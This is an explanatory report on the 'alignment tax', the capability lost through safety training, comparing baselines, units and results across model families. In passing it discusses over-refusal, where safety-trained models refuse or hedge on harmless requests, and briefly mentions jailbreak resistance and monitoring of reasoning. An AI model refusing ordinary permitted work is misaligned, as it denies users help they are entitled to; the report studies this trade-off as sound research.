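# The Alignment Tax: Does the Capability Cost of Safety Training Have One Size, or Does It Vary by Model, Method and Task?

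## What is the alignment tax, and what would it mean for it to be stable?

The alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses when its developers train it to be safe. If a model solved 60% of the problems on a mathematics test before safety training and solves 55% afterwards, its alignment tax on that test is five percentage points. Published estimates range from losses of about thirty percentage points to gains, yet researchers and journalists still write about "the" alignment tax as if it were a single amount. Whether a single amount exists depends partly on the evidence and partly on what one means by it.

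### How developers train and test a language model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters (weights) so that it gets better at guessing the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The model gains most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, but it is still hard to use. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because on many web pages one question follows another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

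They describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT through further training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes much the same sequence as normal practice.

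Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar purpose but needs no separate reward model. It uses the same kind of data, pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For instance, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, about 26,000 of which concerned safety.

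Training after pretraining serves many purposes, and safety training is the part that aims to reduce harmful outputs. Much of it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a request for help with building a bomb, which a harmless assistant should politely decline. A model can learn this too broadly and refuse or hedge on harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. InstructGPT showed a milder, related problem, giving long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told the people rating the answers to reward humility about what one knows.

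Researchers use capability benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a standard way of marking them, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. GSM8K has school-level mathematics word problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and HumanEval has short programming tasks that a computer checks by running the model's code.

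### The definition and its sign

Sun and colleagues define the tax by a subtraction. In words, it is:

alignment tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after safety training

The alignment tax is positive if the model scores lower after safety training and negative if it scores higher. A negative tax is called an alignment bonus. The baseline is the model that supplies the "before" score. Some researchers call this quantity the "safety tax".

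A fall from 60% to 42% is a loss of 18 percentage points, or 30% of the original score. A writer who reports "a 30% loss" could therefore mean 30 percentage points or 30% of the original score.

An average can also hide differences between tasks. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. This changes pretraining, so it isn't safety training in the sense above, but the capability loss can be calculated by the same subtraction. After identical fine-tuning, the model averaged 45% on seven benchmarks, against 49% for the model without the extra documents. The gap was eleven points on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and zero on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions. Pretraining was too expensive for the team to repeat its runs, so some of the eleven-point gap may be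 due to chance.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates the performance tax (the model does worse than an unaligned baseline) from the development tax (money, computing and researchers' time) and the time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). These taxes can differ greatly in size. InstructGPT's main training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, while the whole alignment process took about nine months by Leike's account. This report defines the alignment tax as a performance tax measured in benchmark points, although Leike would prefer to state it as the extra computing needed to make up for the loss.

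### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the cost he would incur by insisting on alignment if there turned out to be a tension between an AI being competent and it robustly trying to do what he wants. He posted the slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and in a comment there the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* keeps this broad sense. It also records Christiano's distinction between finding ways to get developers to pay the tax, for example by helping rivals to coordinate, and doing research that makes it smaller.

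Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, brought the term into the literature on language models in December 2021. They headed the relevant passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", allowing for gains as well as losses. They tested a much milder intervention than safety training. They gave the model a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and also fine-tuned a version of the model to behave as though the prompt were there. They compared scores for programming and for predicting words with and without the prompt. The loss in performance varied with model size and was small for the largest models, but Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce capabilities.

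Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to RLHF a few months later. Their training lowered scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a commonsense test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective back in removed most of the loss. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three, so the tax varied by task even within one model. How much of the loss came from making the model safer is debatable, since InstructGPT had mainly learned to follow instructions and in most cases followed harmful ones too.

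### Why the size matters

The alignment tax is usually discussed as a barrier to adoption. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that this would leave an incentive to keep highly capable systems unaligned. Tice and colleagues make the same point and count difficulty of implementation as part of the tax. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch suppliers.

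The evidence for this argument is thinner than its popularity suggests. Leike's main example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He notes that the products also differed in other ways. He adds that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size, so for them alignment was an improvement. For AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete for customers, he thinks a tenfold performance tax could be acceptable. Still, researchers work as though the tax matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise safety training methods and judged the agents' work by both the gain in safety and how much general capability the models kept.

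People also make conflicting general claims about the tax, which lead to opposite conclusions. Under the topic *alignment tax*, LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, lists a 2021 post by Steven Byrnes whose title calls trade-offs between safety and capabilities "inevitable", and a 2024 post that argues for a negative tax. If safety always carries a tax, competition will tend to push developers to drop it, and so, as Leike concludes, companies cannot accept a significant tax unless somebody enforces common standards. A negative tax would give developers their own reasons to adopt safety measures, which would weaken the case for enforcement.

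Statements of both kinds also appear outside forums. *SafeSteer* (2026), which presents a training method from three Beijing universities, opens by observing that alignment "often degrades" general capabilities. The summary at the top of 苗's (2026) article *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists an alignment tax of about 30% of performance among the basic defects of RLHF. It names no model or test, and it is unclear whether the 30% is a proportion or a number of points. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) instead found a negative tax for process supervision, a way of training a model on mathematics that rewards each sound step of the working and not just the right final answer. They thought this could encourage developers to adopt what they regard as the safer method, but added that nobody knew how far the result would apply beyond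 mathematics.

### Four meanings of "stable"

Whether the tax is stable depends on how it changes from one setting to another. A setting is one combination of model, baseline, training method, amount of safety gained and capability test. "Stable" could mean at least four things.

| What "stable" could mean | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The same number everywhere | Every model loses 5 points, whatever the method and the test. |
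| The same sign everywhere | Losses run from 1 point to 20, but no model ever gains. |
| A different number that follows a known rule | A model with 1 billion parameters loses 8 points, and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size. |
| A known spread of numbers | The average loss is 4 points and two settings in three fall between 1 and 7, but nobody can say beforehand which ones. |

Evidence can refute one of these claims without refuting another. Suppose careful measurements on three models find losses of 2, 6 and 15 points. If the differences are larger than chance in the choice of test questions would produce, there is no single number, but safety training may still always cost something. A fourth model that gains 3 points would refute that claim too. It would not necessarily refute the idea of a rule, since a rule could predict gains for some settings and losses for others.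 It would also be consistent with the invented spread in the table. If that spread is bell-shaped, roughly one setting in eleven should show a gain.

The alignment tax could stay within the same range year after year even if no one can predict it from the model's size, the training method or the kind of test. But that range would only apply to settings like those it was measured in. A new way of training models could produce taxes outside it even if all the old measurements were correct.

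Most general claims about the alignment tax need one of the two stronger meanings. The claim that RLHF has a flat 30% tax assumes a single number, and the claim that the tax is "inevitable" assumes that its sign never changes. InstructGPT's results count against both, although they come from one family of models and from training that was only partly about safety. A single number is also doubtful because the tax can have several sources. Sun and colleagues study how safety training interferes with skills the model already has, but they say that the choice of data, the calibration of refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks can also contribute. These effects are unlikely to add up to the same total in every setting. A rule or a spread would still be useful to developers, since a rule would let them forecast the tax for a particular model and a spread would at least show how bad a loss to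 plan for.

Testing whether the alignment tax has one size or varies requires results from many studies. The standard statistical method for combining them is meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise results. It can estimate both the average effect and how much the true effect varies between studies.

The published results may not be alike enough for this treatment. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, a field much wider than the alignment tax. They declined to calculate any pooled effect because they judged that the benchmarks, the assumptions about attackers and the ways of scoring answers differed too much for it to be meaningful.

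## What does a study compare when it reports a tax?

The formula from Sun and colleagues defines the alignment tax as a subtraction. Researchers who use it have to choose a "before" model, a fixed set of tests and a unit for the score, and the tax they report depends on those choices. The formula doesn't include how much safer the model became, so two training runs can have the same tax even if one made the model far safer than the other.

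Some researchers also change the formula. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, uses the same subtraction but replaces any negative result with zero, so an alignment bonus cannot show up. If one model loses 4 points and another gains 4, the average tax is zero with plain subtraction and 2 points when negative results are set to zero.

### The Safety Tax experiment

*Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper by Huang, Hu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports enough scores to show how much each choice matters. Its experiment, called the Safety Tax experiment from here on, tested whether safety training could make reasoning models safer without making them worse at reasoning. Reasoning models are trained to write out their working at length before they answer. The paper that introduced SafeChain, one of the experiment's two datasets, had reported that training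 on it could even improve some benchmark scores.

Huang and colleagues downloaded three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek32B) and LIMO32B. They report that all three began as Qwen-32B-instruct and differ in the reasoning training that other teams then gave them. An instruct model is a pretrained model that its developer has trained to follow instructions.

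They fine-tuned each reasoning model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the examples five times (five epochs) and adjusting all of the model's weights. They did this separately with two datasets:

- **DirectRefusal**, which they built themselves, has the same short piece of working in every example ("I should not answer this question!"), followed by a refusal.
- **SafeChain** has long working that varies with the request. In one example the user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the working runs through the user's possible motives, the law and the potential harm before arriving at a polite refusal.

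The team measured capability with three benchmarks. AIME24 is the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA has multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, and MATH500 has 500 difficult mathematics problems. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection and had another model judge the answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers judged harmful, so a lower score is safer. The questions were new to the models, but the requests in DirectRefusal also came from BeaverTails, which may have given DirectRefusal an advantage.

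These are the results for s1.1-32B, in per cent:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model (Qwen-32B-instruct) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

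Reasoning training raised the average capability score by 22.6 points but also raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4. DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered capability by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain roughly halved the harmful score and lowered capability much less.

For all three models, Huang and colleagues published GPQA and harmful scores:

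| Model | GPQA: s1.1-32B | GPQA: DeepSeek32B | GPQA: LIMO32B | Harmful score: s1.1-32B | Harmful score: DeepSeek32B | Harmful score: LIMO32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 40.40 | 40.40 | 40.40 | 16.70 | 16.70 | 16.70 |
| Reasoning model | 58.59 | 55.56 | 49.49 | 60.40 | 50.70 | 29.50 |
| + DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 40.40 | 34.85 | 0.80 | 6.30 | 1.20 |
| + SafeChain | 51.52 | 54.55 | 41.41 | 30.80 | 42.10 | 30.50 |

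All six safety-trained models scored 1 to 23 points lower on GPQA than the reasoning models they came from. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But they used only supervised fine-tuning, and said the result might not carry over to reinforcement learning.

### The baseline

Huang and colleagues used the reasoning model as the baseline. The average score of s1.1-32B fell from 63.40 to 32.49 with DirectRefusal and to 56.31 with SafeChain, which makes taxes of 30.9 and 7.1 points. With the instruct model as the baseline, the "before" score would be 40.76. The tax would then be 8.3 points for DirectRefusal and minus 15.6 points for SafeChain, so the same SafeChain model would have an alignment bonus. (These two figures, and the other recalculations below, are this report's own, worked out from the published scores.)

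Both taxes drop by 22.6 points because the reasoning training had added that much. Comparing against the instruct model shows whether reasoning training and safety training together leave the model more capable than it was at the start, which might matter to somebody deciding whether to replace an older chat model. The reasoning model is the better baseline for measuring how much safety training reduces capability, because only the safety training separates the two scores. The instruct model is also a poor stand-in for a model without safety training, since it already gave harmful answers to only 17% of the BeaverTails questions. Compared with the instruct model, the SafeChain version is more capable but less safe.

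An instruct baseline can also make the tax larger. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for comparison. Averaged over four benchmarks, the tax is smaller against the instruct model (21.7 points) than against the reasoning model (39.3 points). But on one of the four, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro, the instruct model scored 57.4%, the reasoning model 28.7% and the safety-trained model 11.5%, so the tax is 45.9 points against the instruct model and 17.2 against the reasoning model. The reasoning model's low score may be partly due to a 5,000-token limit on the working and answer together, which a model that writes at length is more likely to hit.

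The name a study gives its baseline doesn't always show which model it means. Huang and colleagues call the instruct model the "base model", while Xie and colleagues use the same label for the reasoning model. Sun and colleagues define "before" as the pretrained model, but their main experiments start from instruct versions of Llama and Qwen, which had already been through further training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the capability loss from safety training across languages. Its baseline is an "unaligned counterpart" of each safety-trained model, so that differences in how well a model handles each language aren't counted as losses from safety training.

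Another possible baseline is a model that nobody trains. Sun, Liu and colleagues propose a method that mixes safety examples with reasoning examples. To analyse it, they compare each training step with the step that the reasoning examples alone would have produced. By this measure, a model can score higher than it did at the start and still show a tax, if it would have improved more without the safety examples.

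### The capability test

For s1.1-32B trained on the DirectRefusal dataset, the tax is 26.7 points on AIME24, 23.2 on GPQA and 42.8 on MATH500. For the same model trained on SafeChain, it is 10.0, 7.1 and 4.2. The tax on MATH500 is the largest of the three for DirectRefusal but the smallest for SafeChain. A study that used only MATH500 would therefore report a tax about ten times as large for DirectRefusal as for SafeChain, while one that used only AIME24 would report a tax less than three times as large.

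The average tax also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Huang and colleagues weighted all three equally, although AIME24 has 30 problems and MATH500 has 500. SafeChain's ten-point tax on AIME24 is a difference of three problems. If every question counted equally, the average tax would rise from 30.9 to 36.8 points for DirectRefusal and fall from 7.1 to 5.2 for SafeChain. The reweighted figures assume the 198-question version of GPQA, which fits the published percentages. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention, but it lets a few competition problems move the average, and small tests also have large sampling errors.

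These benchmarks all count correct answers to difficult questions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* instead measures how much less useful a model's responses to harmless questions become. A model that began hedging on ordinary requests but solved mathematics problems as well as before would be less useful by that measure but show no tax on MATH500. In their review, Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that studies of the alignment tax capture different aspects of the trade-off, and they argue for measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness on tasks together.

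### The safety gain

The two datasets in the Safety Tax experiment did not make the models equally safe, so their taxes are prices for different things. One rough correction is to divide the capability lost by the reduction in the harmful score. Huang and colleagues don't report this ratio, but their GPQA results give the following:

| Model and dataset | GPQA points lost | Points of harmful score removed | Points lost per point removed |
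|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 59.6 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek32B, DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 44.4 | 0.34 |
| LIMO32B, DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 7.1 | 29.6 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek32B, SafeChain | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| LIMO32B, SafeChain | 8.1 | −1.0 | none |

The correction changes the ranking of the models. With DirectRefusal, LIMO32B lost the fewest points on GPQA but the most per point of safety gained, because it started as the least harmful of the three reasoning models. The correction also narrows the gap between the datasets. On s1.1-32B, the tax with DirectRefusal was more than three times the tax with SafeChain, but the loss per point of safety gained was only about 1.6 times as high.

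There is no meaningful ratio for LIMO32B with SafeChain. The model lost 8 points on GPQA while its harmful score rose by 1 point, so by this test it had a tax and no safety gain. DeepSeek32B had the smallest tax in the table, a one-point loss on GPQA, but it remained the most harmful of the six safety-trained models, with a harmful score of 42. Someone who saw only the GPQA result might conclude that SafeChain makes this model safe with almost no loss of capability.

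An important weakness of the ratio is that it treats every point of safety as reducing capability by the same amount. Lowering the harmful score from 60 to 30 may well reduce capability less than lowering it from 30 to 1, in which case SafeChain has a low ratio partly because it made only the easier reduction. A fairer comparison would train models on each dataset until they reached the same harmful score and then compare capability. Huang and colleagues instead fixed the amount of training at 1,000 examples and five epochs.

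The size of the safety gain also depends on the safety test. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, a dataset whose examples work through whether a request is harmful before answering it. The average capability score fell by 36.7 points. On three safety tests, the average share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 98.4%, a gain of 60.1 points. But on BeaverTails, the share of harmful answers fell from 55.1% to 40.0%, a gain of only 15.1 points. The model therefore lost 0.6 capability points per point of safety gained on the three tests, and 2.4 per point gained on BeaverTails.

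### The unit

The same change in scores can look very different in percentage points than in relative terms. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.33% to 0.53%, a loss of 2.8 points, or 84% of the original score. Across their six tests of general capability, the average loss was 5.1 points and the average relative loss was 21%.

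Their headline figure for the same training run is an "average gain" of 33.98%, which is the average relative change over ten tests, four of which measure safety. On one of those four, WildChat, the score rose from 16.0 to 65.8, an increase of 311%, which accounts for about 31 of the 34 percentage points. Sun and colleagues warn that the average combines unlike benchmarks and tell readers to check it against the individual results. The capability tests show a loss, so a reader who took the average for a measure of capability would mistake that loss for a large gain.

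A study can also compare something other than benchmark scores. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) separated performance, cost and date when comparing AI systems, and argued that the distinction helps in discussing how aligned AI might lose out to unaligned AI. Jan Leike later distinguished similarly between performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

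Leike's rough guess for the development tax is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost does not depend on model size, so the percentage would have been lower for a larger model. The time-to-deployment tax had fallen from nine months to about three by the time he wrote, because OpenAI could reuse its code and data. He expected this reuse to stop saving time once models were given tasks that people find hard to judge.

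A method can have a low tax of one kind and a high tax of another. In the Safety Tax experiment, SafeChain had the lower performance tax, but training s1.1-32B on it took 47% longer because the model had to process SafeChain's long reasoning. That is a higher development tax, but the difference was trivial here, since training took about fifteen minutes instead of ten on eight graphics processors.

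Leike prefers to measure performance taxes in a unit that translates into money. He asks how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when answering, to match the unaligned model's performance. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One way to use extra computing is to generate several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers where the unaligned model needed one, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%.

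Leike's second example is a model that needs four answers on 10% of its tasks. He calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but this seems to be a slip. The model would have generated one answer anyway, so it generates only three extra answers on those tasks, and the extra computing is 3 × 10% = 30%. His first example does leave the original answer out of the calculation. The figure of 40% would be right if the model discarded an ordinary attempt before generating four new answers, but he doesn't describe that.

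Converting the Safety Tax scores into this unit can turn losses of 43 and 27 percentage points into the same tax. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B solved 48.8% of the problems on MATH500, down from 91.6%. Suppose it has the same chance on every problem, its attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. Three attempts would then solve 87% of the problems and four would solve 93%, so the model needs four attempts to regain its old score, a tax of 300%. The same calculation for AIME24, where the score fell from 40.0% to 13.3%, also gives four attempts and 300%. These assumptions are generous. If safety training has left the model unable to solve certain problems at all, more attempts may never restore the old score, and the tax in computing would then have no finite value.

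Recent studies that measure a tax in computing mostly examine techniques related to safety training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that check a model's conversations for harmful content. The first version added 23.7% to the computing required, and the newer one adds about 1%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing needed to replace a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer but whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

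In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead measured a penalty in training compute. They wanted to remove knowledge of biology from a language model, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their method confines what the model learns from biology texts to a small set of weights during pretraining, then sets those weights to zero. The way they calculated the penalty could also apply to safety training, although their method is not safety training as defined here.

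They first trained four ordinary models of different sizes on Wikipedia and fitted a curve relating computing to loss, the model's average error in predicting text:

loss = α × C^(−β)

C is the computing used in training, and α and β are constants that they estimated from the four models. They then used the curve to find how much computing an ordinary model would have needed to match the final loss of the model with biology removed. If an ordinary model could have reached that loss with 5% less computing, the penalty is 5%.

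That was the penalty on general topics such as culture and history, though the paper gives 6% elsewhere. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which are close to biology, the penalty was 38%. Simply leaving biology articles out of the training data gave a penalty of minus 10% on general topics. This was a gain, and it came from spending the same total computing on the articles that remained. All these results come from a model with 254 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the models in the Safety Tax experiment.

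Their unit can express the benefit as well as the cost. On biology, the penalty was 99%, meaning an ordinary model could have learned as much biology with 1% of the computing. Leaving out the biology articles gave a penalty of 95%. Benchmark studies of safety training, by contrast, usually measure the cost as a loss of correct answers and the benefit as a fall in harmful ones, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

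## Does the tax depend on the model?

How a developer trains a model often affects the alignment tax more than the model's size does. Two Anthropic papers from 2021 and 2022 are the source of the common claim that small models lose capability from safety training and large models lose little or none. Later results fit that claim in some model families and contradict it in others.

### The origin of the claim

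Askell and colleagues tested models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two programming tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, a prompt containing fourteen example conversations made the smaller models perform significantly worse and the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. The team thought the long prompt confused the small models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and the loss did not depend markedly on model size. Changing the format of the LAMBADA questions affected scores far more than the prompt did.

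The stronger evidence came a few months later from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They applied RLHF to Anthropic's models and averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, commonsense and word prediction. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy. The 13-billion and 52-billion models gained when the prompt held only the question (zero-shot testing) and scored about the same as before when it also held worked examples (few-shot testing). TriviaQA, a trivia test, was an exception to the gains. RLHF also lowered HumanEval scores for small programming models and raised them modestly for large ones, but giving the largest model a good prompt without RLHF worked slightly better.

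Bai and colleagues were not surprised, since larger models learn new skills from fewer examples and forget less. But they noted that people had produced the feedback data by talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better than small ones.

Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the tester wants, and RLHF may teach it much the same thing. If so, the large models' zero-shot bonus came mostly from understanding the questions better, and it disappeared in few-shot tests because the examples had already made the questions clear.

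### Losses at 175 billion parameters

OpenAI's results from the same period don't fit the claim. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of three sizes, once with ordinary RLHF and once with some of the original pretraining objective mixed in. The table gives the alignment tax on five few-shot tests, calculated from the paper's published scores, in points on each test's own scale. That scale is accuracy for HellaSwag and overlap with a reference answer or translation for the others. In QuAC, the model answers questions in a conversation about a passage.

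| Test | RLHF: 1.3B | RLHF: 6B | RLHF: 175B | With pretraining mixed in: 1.3B | With pretraining mixed in: 6B | With pretraining mixed in: 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| SQuAD | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| QuAC | 4.2 | 1.2 | 9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

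With ordinary RLHF, the largest model had the largest tax on all five tests and the 6-billion-parameter model had the smallest. The largest model started with the highest scores, so it could lose more points, but its losses were also the largest relative to its starting scores. Mixing in pretraining removed most of the tax at every size. On SQuAD, mixing in pretraining changed the 175-billion-parameter model's result by 18 points, while increasing model size from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters under ordinary RLHF changed the result by 8.

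Results on other tests were less regular. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary RLHF raised the largest model's few-shot score by almost 10 points and lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's by the same amount. RTE has only 277 questions, so chance could account for part of this difference.

HellaSwag appears in both companies' papers. Anthropic's 52-billion model improved on it after RLHF, while OpenAI's 175-billion model got worse unless pretraining was mixed in. The difference can't be put down to size, because the companies did several other things differently:

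- OpenAI fine-tuned its models on example answers before the reinforcement learning. Anthropic did all of its fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, apart from a step that built the effect of a prompt into the model.
- Anthropic trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. OpenAI did not include harmlessness training, as Bai and colleagues point out.
- OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes, so its largest model learned from a much smaller judge.
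- Anthropic listed the possible answers in its multiple-choice questions, a format that tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores.

The two companies also started from different pretrained models. Together, their results show that a large model can have either a tax or a bonus.

### The argument for a negative tax

Some people go further and argue that making models safer can make them more capable. The fullest statement of this view is a 2024 LessWrong post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which relies partly on Bai and colleagues' results. Its main example is RLHF, which makes a model's output less toxic and dangerous. All the leading developers use RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment. The post argues that they would fall behind without it, because a model like GPT-4 is far more useful than its pretrained version. The post also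 cites OpenAI's o1 models, which did four times as well on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). It attributes this to rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, the approach that Lightman and colleagues had found to have a negative tax in mathematics.

The post recommends that researchers look for techniques that improve the whole trade-off. A model trained with such a technique would be both safer and more capable than one trained without it, though some conflicts between safety and performance would remain.

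In the comments, one critic objected to the comparison with a pretrained model. RLHF rewards both helpful and harmless answers, and the critic doubted that removing the reward for harmlessness would make the model any less capable. By that reasoning, the bonus comes from the helpfulness training, and the harmlessness training still carries a tax, if only because users complain about refusals. Another critic raised opportunity cost, arguing that safety work still carries a tax if the developer could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. A third pointed out that alignment research might make AI more useful on average while a safe transformative AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

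Answering the first critic's objection requires comparing a model trained for helpfulness alone with one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The reply was right that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its pretrained version, and that this difference goes far beyond refusals, but it again compared a model that has had RLHF with one that has had none. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of model the objection calls for, and people judging only helpfulness preferred the ones trained for helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues thought this was partly because their data trained models to avoid harmful requests and had few examples of constructive responses to them, but they still expected some real tension to remain.

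Their evidence suggests that this tension is smaller in large models, but they measured it in the preference models that score answers, not in the assistants themselves. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

### The same methods in two model families

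In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of safety training on seven reasoning models from two families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Their own method, ThinkSafe, has each model write its own training examples. They put an instruction to refuse before harmful requests, so that the model reasons about the danger and declines. A separate safety classifier removes unsafe answers. The model then trains on the remaining answers and its own responses to harmless requests.

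The other five methods were DirectRefusal, SafeChain, STAR-1, SafeKey and SafePath. STAR-1 and SafeKey train on reasoning written by a larger model, and SafePath teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder. All six runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights.

The table shows the alignment tax in percentage points, calculated from average scores on AIME24, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. "R1" stands for DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

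| Method | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | R1 1.5B | R1 7B | R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 4.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| SafeChain | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | −2.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 3.6 |
| STAR-1 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| SafePath | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| SafeKey | 2.9 | 2.2 | −1.4 | −2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
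| ThinkSafe | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −3.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Every method lowers capability in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and raises it in the one with 8 billion. Bai and colleagues would have predicted roughly this pattern, though the change from loss to gain comes below 10 billion parameters. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, however, the largest model has the largest tax with every method.

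The likely reason is that the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models have different origins. DeepSeek made the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models from Qwen models and the 8-billion model from one of Meta's Llama models. SafeChain had practically no effect on the capability of the 7-billion model but reduced that of the 8-billion model by 3.6 points, although the two are almost the same size. Origin seems to matter more here than size, but one Llama-based model is too few to conclude that Llama models in general lose more capability.

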